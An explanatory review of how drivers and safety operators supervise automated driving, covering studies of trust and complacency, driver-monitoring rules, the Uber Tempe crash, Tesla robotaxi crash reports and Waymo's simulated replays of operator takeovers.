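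Oncoming traffic often forces drivers to choose between overtaking a cyclist at once and braking to wait. In *Modeling Drivers’ Strategy When Overtaking Cyclists in the Presence of Oncoming Traffic*, Rasch and Dozza (2022) analysed how 18 people driving manually on a test track made this choice behind a robot cyclist. The car approached at 70 km/h, the cyclist rode at 20 km/h and a robot vehicle came the other way at up to 40 km/h. A model based only on the distances between the car, the cyclist and the oncoming vehicle predicted the choice with 90% accuracy on data not used to fit it.

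The closing speed in that test was 50 km/h, so a supervising driver with a two-second response would again need 42 m to slow to the cyclist's speed. At that distance, contact is three seconds away. Euro NCAP rewards collision warnings that come at least 1.7 seconds before contact with a cyclist ahead. A warning at 1.7 seconds comes when the gap is 24 m and leaves the driver 0.7 seconds to respond before braking hard. A driver who knows that the car is poor at detecting cyclists therefore has to decide well before any such warning whether to overtake or wait.

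### Looking again without slowing down

People may change where they look after an encounter without changing how fast they drive. *Truck drivers' behavior in encounters with vulnerable road users at intersections* (Schindler and Bianchi Piccinini, 2021) offers a hint of this from 13 professional drivers, who drove an articulated lorry by hand around a Swedish test track. The researchers told the drivers that the study's purpose was to test a steering aid.

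Each driver completed a training lap, two ordinary laps, one lap with a cyclist dummy, one with a pedestrian dummy and a final ordinary lap. The cyclist dummy moved beside the lorry towards a junction where the driver had to turn right across the dummy's path. The pedestrian dummy crossed in front of the lorry at another right turn. Speed data were available for 11 of the drivers.

| Lowest speed at the turn | Lap 2 (ordinary) | Lap 3 (ordinary) | Lap with the dummy | Lap 6 (ordinary) |
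|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn where the cyclist appeared | 7.8 km/h | 8.6 km/h | 3.3 km/h | 7.8 km/h |
| Turn where the pedestrian appeared | 1.8 km/h | 3.7 km/h | 0.9 km/h | 4.3 km/h |

Drivers slowed much more when a dummy was present, and reached their lowest speed farther from the junction. On the final lap, they looked towards the front right more often at the first turn than on the earlier ordinary laps. At the second turn, their glance pattern resembled that of the pedestrian lap. Schindler and Bianchi Piccinini interpret these glance changes as learning, but the drivers took the first turn at about their original speed and the second slightly faster than before.

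This pattern is plausible, because glancing takes a driver almost no effort while slowing a lorry lengthens the trip. But the evidence for it is thin. The researchers did not report a statistical test of the change in glances, and each driver had met each dummy only once, in an encounter designed to be mild. No automation had failed either, so the drivers had learned that someone might be at the junction, not that a car cannot be relied on to detect that person.

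### How much one miss should count

How far a miss should change a driver's expectations depends on how much weight they give it. The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from measurements of drivers. Suppose that a car has handled 50 cyclists correctly. One simple estimate of the chance that it will miss the next is

(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2) = 1/52 ≈ 1.9%

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate above zero before the first miss. If the car then misses a cyclist, the estimate rises to 2/53, or 3.8%, because this rule gives the miss the same weight as each of the 50 successes.

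A driver who has just had a fright may give it much more. In a common model of learning, the estimate m moves a fixed fraction w of the way towards each new outcome x, which is 1 for a miss and 0 for a success:

new m = (1 − w)m + wx

With w = 0.2, a single miss raises the estimate from 1.9% to about 21.5%. Each later success multiplies it by 0.8, so about three successes halve it.

| Estimated chance of a miss | After 50 successes | After one miss | After ten more successes |
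|---|---|---|---|
| All events count equally | 1.9% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Each new event has a weight of 0.2 | 1.9% | 21.5% | 2.3% |

The driver who gives recent events more weight becomes much more cautious after the miss, but after ten successes this driver is less cautious than the one who counts all events equally. On a busy street in Amsterdam, a car may pass ten cyclists in a couple of minutes, so a driver who slowed down after the miss could return to the old speed before the journey ends, even though the software has not changed.

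A single estimate for all cyclists also leaves out the conditions in which the car missed one. If 45 of the 50 successes came by day and five at night, and the car then missed a cyclist at night, the equal-weight rule gives a 2% chance of a miss by day and 25% at night. The night figure is very rough because it rests on only six encounters, but it still gives the driver a reason to slow down at night without doing so all day. Ten successes in daylight should not make anyone more confident in how the car performs in the dark.

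Caution can also stop a driver from learning. Someone who takes over before every cyclist never finds out whether the car would have braked, and so couldn't tell if a software update had fixed the weakness.

### Five drives and then a silent failure

The Munich study tested what happens when drivers see a long run of successes before the first silent failure. Each person drove the same 25-minute simulated commute five times, with a day or two between drives. Before each drive, the researchers reminded the drivers to monitor the system. They also asked them to imagine driving home after a busy day and to make the journey comfortable. A phone holder and a tablet were within reach.

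For 22 drivers, the automation worked perfectly until the fifth drive, when the car failed to react to a construction barricade. Another 23 drivers faced the same failure, but they had also met five announced limits of the automation on every drive. The failure began 50 m before the barricade, when the car did not respond to a 10 km/h speed-limit sign. Nkusi and colleagues counted an intervention as late if it came after the sign.

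| Response to the silent failure | No announced limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened after the sign, or not at all | 19 (86%) | 15 (65%) |
| Time to collision fell below 1.5 s | 8 (36%) | 4 (17%) |
| Hit the barricade | 2 (9%) | 1 (4%) |

Nkusi and colleagues give the critical cases as 42% and 27% of the late drivers, not of all drivers. A driver who braked half a second after the sign counted as late but still had about five seconds before the barricade, so the number of critical cases is a better measure of danger than the number of late drivers. There were half as many critical cases among drivers who had encountered announced limits.

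Those drivers also responded sooner overall (p = 0.039). If one driver were picked at random from each group, the one who had met limits would be quicker about two times in three. The counts of late drivers and collisions are weaker evidence. If the limits made no difference, a gap at least as large as 19 late drivers against 15 would arise by chance about 17% of the time, and two collisions against one is no evidence of a difference.

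The researchers tested one group in spring 2024 and the other in autumn, and did not assign drivers at random. About 35% of the group with limits drove every day, compared with 14% of the other group, so more regular driving could explain part of the quicker response in the group with limits.

Nkusi and colleagues' conclusion that meeting limits calibrated drivers' trust has a similar problem. The group with limits averaged 3.21 on a five-point trust scale, against 3.54 for the group without, but the groups already differed significantly before the first drive (p = 0.017), when neither had met a limit. Trust also did not change significantly differently between the groups over the five drives. The announced limits may still have helped by letting drivers practise taking over up to 25 times before the failure.

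In both groups, trust measured before each drive rose over the first few drives and then levelled off. An earlier road study of adaptive cruise control, which Nkusi and colleagues cite, found that trust stabilised at the fifth of ten drives. In Munich, trust fell after the silent failure. That was the last drive, so nobody knows how long the drop would have lasted or whether these drivers would have slowed down the next time.

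Drivers in both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time, and that share did not change significantly. In the group without announced limits, individual glances away seemed to get longer over the first four drives, though the researchers did not test this trend statistically. The group with announced limits spent more time looking at the instruments, which Nkusi and colleagues treat as better monitoring. But those glances counted as time away from the road, so they had replaced glances at other things off the road. Watching the dashboard helps drivers notice a limit that the car announces there, but not a failure that comes without a warning.

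### Four weeks on the motorway

Longer trials suggest that drivers start out careful and then relax. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 for four weeks and filmed them at the wheel. The car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, steered and kept its distance from the vehicle ahead on motorways and similar roads. Three groups drove between 2016 and 2019, and software updates changed the system between groups. The table shows how often drivers were using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing other tasks that occupied their eyes and hands.

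| Share of driving time | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, groups A and B did fewer such things with the automation on than when driving by hand. By the last two weeks, they did more of them with the automation on. Group A also drove with both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of its time with Pilot Assist, up from 0.5%.

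The large increases in groups A and B come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for one hour in total and group B for about 36 minutes. Roughly nine of those 36 minutes involved a distracting task, almost always something like eating or grooming, so a few long periods of eating could have produced much of the increase. The rise in all distracting tasks combined was statistically significant for group B but not for group A.

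Group C provides more data, with almost 26 hours of Pilot Assist, and its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* that driving a lot on roads where the system works well may have produced this immediate effect. The researchers had also emphasised the system's limitations when training groups A and B, but its benefits when training group C.

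The trials measured drivers' activities, not whether they would have noticed a hazard, and took place on roads with few or no cyclists and pedestrians. They support only the conclusion that drivers find other things to do when a system keeps working, and don't show how the same people would behave on a street where the system had recently failed.

### Why Tesla users take over

In interviews, Tesla users described learning to distrust their cars in particular places. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, asked 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta why they switched the systems off. Many did so before anything had gone wrong, because they expected a failure. Their reasons for taking over included pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users.

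Some of these weaknesses were very local. One user always switched Autopilot off before a motorway bend where the map was wrong, then switched it back on. Another tested every update on the same stretches of road. If the car did something "really bad" a few times on one of them, this driver stopped using FSD there until the next update. Retesting lets drivers notice improvements they would miss if they always took over, but it also involves anyone else on the public street in the test.

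Others kept the system on but stayed ready to intervene. One driver held a foot over the brake while waiting to turn left across traffic, and another was ready to brake at a junction where pedestrians could trigger a sign that the car might not recognise. A third said that the car "stops later than you would stop". This driver was fairly sure that it would stop in time but still braked first in about 80% of cases.

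False alarms also led people to stop using the system. After a Tesla braked hard on a motorway in perfect weather and a car behind almost hit it, its driver did not use the system for about a month. This suggests another drawback of setting a car to brake more readily, since a driver who switches the system off because of needless braking also loses its help when there is a real hazard.

These accounts show that some drivers adapt to known weaknesses by taking over early, but not how many do so or how reliably. The researchers recruited users through online Tesla communities, and 91% of those interviewed were men and 30% were engineers, so they probably knew more about the software than most owners. People also tend to remember the failures they caught. Nordhoff and De Winter note that some interventions may have been unnecessary, because nobody can know what the car would have done. Their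 earlier paper on the same interviews also reported complacency, including drivers who tricked the steering-wheel sensor and some who slept.

Watchfulness and inattention may both be reasonable responses to what drivers had experienced. One FSD Beta user had never gone more than about a kilometre without having to do something. A driver like that gets frequent reminders to watch the road, whereas a commuter using Pilot Assist on a motorway might go for days without one. If this explanation is right, a system that fails often keeps its driver alert, and one that almost never fails needs little supervision. The greatest danger to pedestrians may come from a system between the two, which fails rarely enough for the driver to relax but too often to go unsupervised.

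No study has tested that across systems of different reliability on the same streets. Large recordings of everyday driving, such as those the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2019, could help. Nkusi and colleagues know of no published study that has used such recordings mainly to trace how drivers change with repeated use of partial automation.

### What monitoring rules can enforce

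If drivers relax as a system proves reliable, the car has to keep them watching the road. UN Regulation 79, the older international rule for these systems, led carmakers to check for hands on the wheel. Nkusi and colleagues explain that, for new approvals, UN Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor the driver's eyes, with head position as a fallback, and allows hands-free driving while the driver watches the road.

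The Munich simulator followed that rule and a stricter test from Euro NCAP. It warned drivers when they looked away for more than five seconds at once, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period. Drivers could cancel a warning about a single long glance by looking at the road for a fifth of a second, but after repeated glances they had to look ahead for two seconds.

Within those limits, a driver can look away for 4.9 seconds twice every 30 seconds without a warning. At 50 km/h, the car travels 68 m during each glance, more than the 42 m that a supervising driver needs to stop. The drivers in Munich looked away for about 20% of the time on average, below the one-third that the cumulative limit allows, but 12 of the 45 still came within 1.5 seconds of the barricade or hit it.

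Nkusi and colleagues therefore propose stricter rules for cities. A car could track the share of glances away from the road that last longer than about one second, and warn sooner if that share grows over a drive. This would detect gradually lengthening glances that a five-second limit misses, but it would produce more warnings. Some Tesla users have already complained of alerts while their hands were on the wheel, or when sunglasses hid their eyes from the camera. Drivers who receive many mistaken warnings may learn to satisfy the monitor with a quick glance at the road instead of watching the street.

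The researchers also recommend that cars announce possible limits too often rather than too rarely. To protect pedestrians this way, a car would have to recognise conditions in which it often misses people, such as darkness or a row of parked vans, and then ask the driver to take over or slow down by itself. In a city, those conditions may cover much of an evening's drive. Slowing down automatically would then be more practical than repeatedly asking the driver to take over, and it would shorten the stopping distance even if the driver was not paying attention.

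## How safety operators anticipate failures

A Tesla owner usually finds out alone that the car brakes late at a certain junction, whereas a safety operator's employer can pass on what colleagues noticed on the same route the day before. The employer also decides where the car drives, how fast it may go and how long each shift lasts.

### Training and briefings

The fullest public description of the safety operator's job is a set of voluntary recommendations from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2019), with contributions from Daimler, Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Uber. SAE (2020) then added them to J3018, its recommended practice for testing automated vehicles on public roads.

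AVSC makes the operator responsible for anticipating failures and controlling the vehicle if one occurs. It recommends hiring people who have at least three years' driving experience and no recent serious violations, and who like new technology without trusting it naively. In the classroom, trainees learn what each sensor does well and badly. Instructors then introduce faults, or situations the software cannot handle, on a closed track so that trainees can see how a failing car behaves and practise taking over. Companies should never introduce faults on public roads.

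At least once a day, managers should brief the crew on the route, recent software changes and the system's known limitations. After the trip, the crew reports any problems, and the company adds new limitations to the list for later shifts. If one operator catches a failure near a cyclist, the others can learn about it before they encounter it themselves.

Uber's programme before the 2018 crash in Tempe is the best-documented real example, because the NTSB interviewed operators and examined company records. Training lasted at least three weeks and included closed-course practice with motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians on and away from crosswalks. Uber told operators to hold their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal. Operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, the situation that led to the crash, but they may not have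 known how badly the software predicted such crossings.

Other companies have published less. Waymo's own account, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), reports that the company chose operators with good driving records, taught them defensive driving, had strict rules on handheld phones and monitored them continually for drowsiness. AVSC reports that TÜV SÜD, a certification body, audited how Argo AI selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers. An audit like this can show that a company follows its procedures, but not how often its operators step in when the vehicle misses a pedestrian.

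German law required an operator in the research vehicles that *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (2026) describes. The test car's operator could take over by pressing a button.

The table compares the recommendations with what Uber did before the crash and after it resumed testing.

| | AVSC's recommendation | Uber before the crash | Uber from December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the car | At least two in early testing | Two, then one from autumn 2017 | Two |
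| Working time | 15-minute break every two hours | At most 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 hours at the latest | At most four hours in the driver's seat, with a break after two |
| Checks on attention | Monitoring, with live warnings or periodic review | Cameras, but supervisors rarely watched the videos | Camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor |
| Top speed | None given | 45 mph (72 km/h) | 25 mph (40 km/h) |
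| Route | Planned with known limitations in mind | Five routes in the Tempe area | One-mile loop in Pittsburgh |

AVSC does not recommend a distance at which operators should take over near a pedestrian or cyclist, and the NTSB describes no such rule at Uber, so operators have to judge this for themselves. At 50 km/h, an operator who waits to see whether the car brakes for a pedestrian has about 1.3 seconds left. An operator who takes 1.5 seconds to respond, even with a foot over the pedal, therefore has to start responding before a working car would brake.

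### The operator in Tempe

The Uber test car in Tempe detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road but failed to predict her path, and its operator did not intervene in time. The operator had driven that route 73 times with the automation on. She had never received a reprimand, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB analysed video of the safety operator's face. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The final look began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

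The operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. But the tablet recorded no input from her at that time, and nothing on its screen required any. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the operator that the automation was switching off, and she took control within three seconds. On the same drive, she missed a failure that came without a warning.

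The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. In *Death By Uber 3*, Green objects that the police judged the car's operator by data from people driving conventional cars. Supervising drivers do respond more slowly, in perhaps 1.8 to 2.8 seconds. But the car came out of a bend 74 m before the point of impact, and at 44 mph (71 km/h) it needed about 21 m to stop under full braking. That left 53 m, or 2.7 seconds, to respond, so all but the slowest of those drivers would have stopped in time if they had been watching the road.

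Green's stronger argument is that people inevitably lose vigilance when they passively monitor reliable automation, and that Uber did nothing to compensate. The video stream began before the car reached a public road, so the operator's inattention did not develop gradually during that drive, but it could have developed over the preceding months.

### One operator instead of two

When this operator began her training, Uber put two people in each car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to record unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a tablet. That let the company run more test cars.

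The NTSB concluded that going from two operators to one gave the remaining operator more to do, including occasionally looking away from the road to use the tablet. It also removed somebody who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. A second operator may matter more for keeping the driver attentive than for spotting hazards. Few operators would watch a television programme with a colleague beside them, but a colleague who sees a pedestrian first still has to tell the driver, and at 72 km/h the car travels 20 m every second.

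Uber forbade phone use and had cameras that could have revealed it. Managers said they checked the videos only occasionally, usually after someone reported a possible violation. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber could not produce records showing whether or when it had checked for phone use. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

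The checks Uber did make should have been a warning. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy called for dismissal. Most checks followed a report, so nobody can estimate from those 18 cases how common phone use was.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited the woman's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors in Arizona had said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

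Before it resumed testing, Uber created a separate safety department, let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern, and required at least 30 hours of new training for operators. The NTSB said that adding a second operator and monitoring operators' attention in real time only began to address the failures of oversight.

The lower top speed is the easiest change to evaluate. With a two-second response time and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 69 m to stop from 45 mph but 31 m from 25 mph.

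### Robotaxis with employees on board

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys, each with an observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Tesla has since run some cars without an employee on board.

By November 2026, NHTSA's data on automated driving systems included 43 crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis, up from 22 in July, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph. The highest was 29 mph (47 km/h), according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. The reports cover cars with and without a safety monitor.

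The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, had eight reported crashes within about two months of its public launch (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four happened in the Austin service at 5 mph or less and injured nobody. In one of these, a Cybercab with a safety monitor on board drove into a water-filled pothole.

In the other four crashes, prototypes with a test driver at the wheel collided with cars or SUVs. One prototype had been travelling at 53 mph (85 km/h) before it collided with a car on a Philadelphia highway, and two of the other crashes caused minor injuries. Tesla reports these tests as Level 2 driving, so the crashes appear in the same federal file as those of privately owned Teslas. Tesla withheld the crash descriptions as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the test drivers tried to intervene.

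NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab soon after its launch, according to Insider Monkey's *Tesla (TSLA)’s Driverless Cybercab Draws a Federal Safety Probe*.

Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. Even if that is accurate, the true rate could be almost one injury crash per million miles, at 95% confidence. AutoGuide notes that Tesla's record excludes miles driven with safety monitors and miles driven by test cars with steering wheels. Without those miles, nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate for cars that its employees supervise.

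A list of minor crashes can also give false reassurance about pedestrians. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode in roughly the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In the only two that involved pedestrians, people walking past vandalised a stationary car. None of these incidents showed how poorly the system handled a person crossing away from a crosswalk.

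Employees can also cause collisions by intervening. In one of Uber's 37 cases, the operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes five collisions that happened after a remote operator took control of a Tesla robotaxi. In one, in Austin in July 2025, the safety operator on board could not get the car to move, so a remote operator took over and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla does not say how often remote operators take control, so these five cases do not give a failure rate either.

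Waymo's remote staff normally only advise its cars. The company told a US senator in February 2026 that the staff can also move a blocked car at up to 2 mph, but that they had done so only in training.

### When failures become rarer

The number of missed cyclists whom nobody catches depends on the operator as well as the software:

uncaught misses = N × m × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of encounters with cyclists, m is the software's miss rate and c is the share of misses the operator catches. The table uses illustrative figures for 10,000 encounters.

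| Miss rate | Misses | Share caught | Uncaught misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0% | 1 |

If the software misses a tenth as many pedestrians and cyclists and the operator stays as alert as before, uncaught misses also fall by a factor of ten. But if the operator goes from catching 95% of the software's misses to catching 50%, there are as many uncaught misses as there were before the software improved. An operator who initially fails to catch 5% can get at most 20 times worse, so inattention can't fully cancel a software improvement of more than 20 times.

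There is reasonable evidence that people detect automation failures less well when failures are rare. The NTSB cites research that found this, including work outside driving. AVSC warns that operators have to stay vigilant for longer as the technology improves. Schwall and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect Waymo's operators to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers, because operators do not have to steer or plan a route and can focus fully on monitoring. But they did not measure what share of failures the operators caught.

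Two experiments with ordinary drivers fit the pessimistic view. Drivers in the Leeds simulator, who met a failure in every run, all took over before the car left the road, whereas 28% of those on the Volvo test track crashed at their first failure. But the tasks differed too much to show that rarity explains the gap, and neither group was made up of trained operators. The premise is plausible, but the fall from 95% to 50% is an invented figure.

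Developers would also struggle to measure what share of misses operators catch on the road. If operators catch 95 of 100 misses, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 89% to 98%. If the software improves and there are only ten misses, of which they catch five, the interval widens to 19% to 81%. Developers therefore have less evidence about whether operators are still catching misses as the software gets better. They can gather more by introducing faults on a test track, but operators there may be expecting them.

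Fewer interventions do not necessarily mean better driving. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) analysed 183 interventions by safety drivers in cars that other people were driving remotely. Interventions were more common with the least experienced remote drivers, and most of the decline came within the first 500 km. Better driving is the natural explanation, but interventions would also fall if safety drivers caught fewer mistakes. A company that sees its operators intervene less often needs to find out whether there are fewer mistakes or its operators are missing more of them.

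### What an early takeover hides

A good operator brakes or steers before a missed cyclist is in danger. That protects the cyclist but prevents the developer from finding out what the car would have done. The log can show whether the software had detected the cyclist before the operator intervened. If it hadn't, the software might still have detected the cyclist half a second later and braked in time.

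Suppose a car meets 10,000 cyclists and its operators take over early for 2,000 of them. In the other 8,000 encounters, the car misses eight cyclists, a rate of 0.1%. If it would have missed 2% of the 2,000, that adds 40 misses, and the true rate is 48 in 10,000, or almost 0.5%. A developer who counted only the 8,000 encounters without early takeovers would underestimate the miss rate by a factor of nearly five.

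The missing cases are also unlikely to be a random sample. Operators who have heard in a briefing that the car handles cyclists badly at dusk will take over more often then, so the log will underrepresent the weaknesses operators know best.

Uber asked its operators to label their takeovers. For ten seconds after each one, a tablet showed two icons, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for other odd behaviour by the car. These labels can help engineers decide which cases to examine first, but they record only the operator's opinion of the danger.

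### Replaying the encounter

Engineers can replay an encounter in a simulation to estimate what would have happened if the safety operator had not taken over. Schwall and colleagues describe how Waymo did this with its 2019 test drives around Phoenix, Arizona.

They started the simulated car at the real car's position and speed just before the takeover. They then fed the recorded sensor data to the same version of the software and let it drive on for a few seconds. If the simulated car never overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else, they counted no contact. If it did, they replaced the other person's recorded movements with a model of how a driver, cyclist or pedestrian would try to avoid a collision. If there was still contact, they estimated how severe it would have been.

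The second step matters because people react to what the car does. In an example from Schwall and colleagues, a car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian does not intend to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the replay, the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind appears to run into it. The driver behind had no reason to brake in reality, but probably would have if the car ahead had kept slowing.

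The results cover 6.1 million miles driven with operators and 65,000 driverless miles. The researchers counted 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. Two of the simulated contacts replaced real ones that, according to the replay, would have been worse without the operator. By this estimate, operators prevented 27 contacts entirely.

Three of the 47 collisions involved a pedestrian or cyclist, one real and two simulated. In each, the Waymo had stopped and the person bumped into its right side at low speed. The Waymos never struck a pedestrian or cyclist, even in simulation. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about one such collision per two million miles. The roads had speed limits of 45 mph or less, and fully driverless cars did not operate in heavy rain or dust storms, so the result may not apply to faster roads or worse weather.

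More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in the simulation. The count includes every occasion when the automation was off for any reason, and only a tiny fraction of those concerned safety. A simulated car could also pass a cyclist with 20 cm to spare and still count as no contact. For both reasons, the figure does not mean that operators were almost always wrong to intervene.

The method is least certain for the earliest takeovers, because the simulation has to run longer before the car reaches the cyclist. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) argues that a simulation can replay other people's recorded movements for only about the first second after the car's action changes, before they have had time to respond. If an operator takes control four seconds before the car would have hit a cyclist, the last three seconds depend on a model of what the cyclist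 would have done. Waymo's model gave a single response for each situation, but real cyclists vary in whether they notice the car and move aside.

The recorded sensor data also become less suitable once the operator brakes, because the real car falls behind the simulated one and its cameras record the cyclist from farther away. A cyclist behind a parked van might come into the simulated car's view earlier or later than in the recording. One aim of driving world models, which generate video of a scene, is to predict what the camera would have recorded if the car had acted differently. But an error in a generated image of a cyclist could make the detector look better or worse than it is.

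Developers can still use takeovers that would otherwise teach them little by replaying them. Waymo adds them to a library of situations for testing later software. If a later version brakes for the cyclist in the replay, it has improved on at least that case, though its engineers already knew about the failure when they wrote that version.
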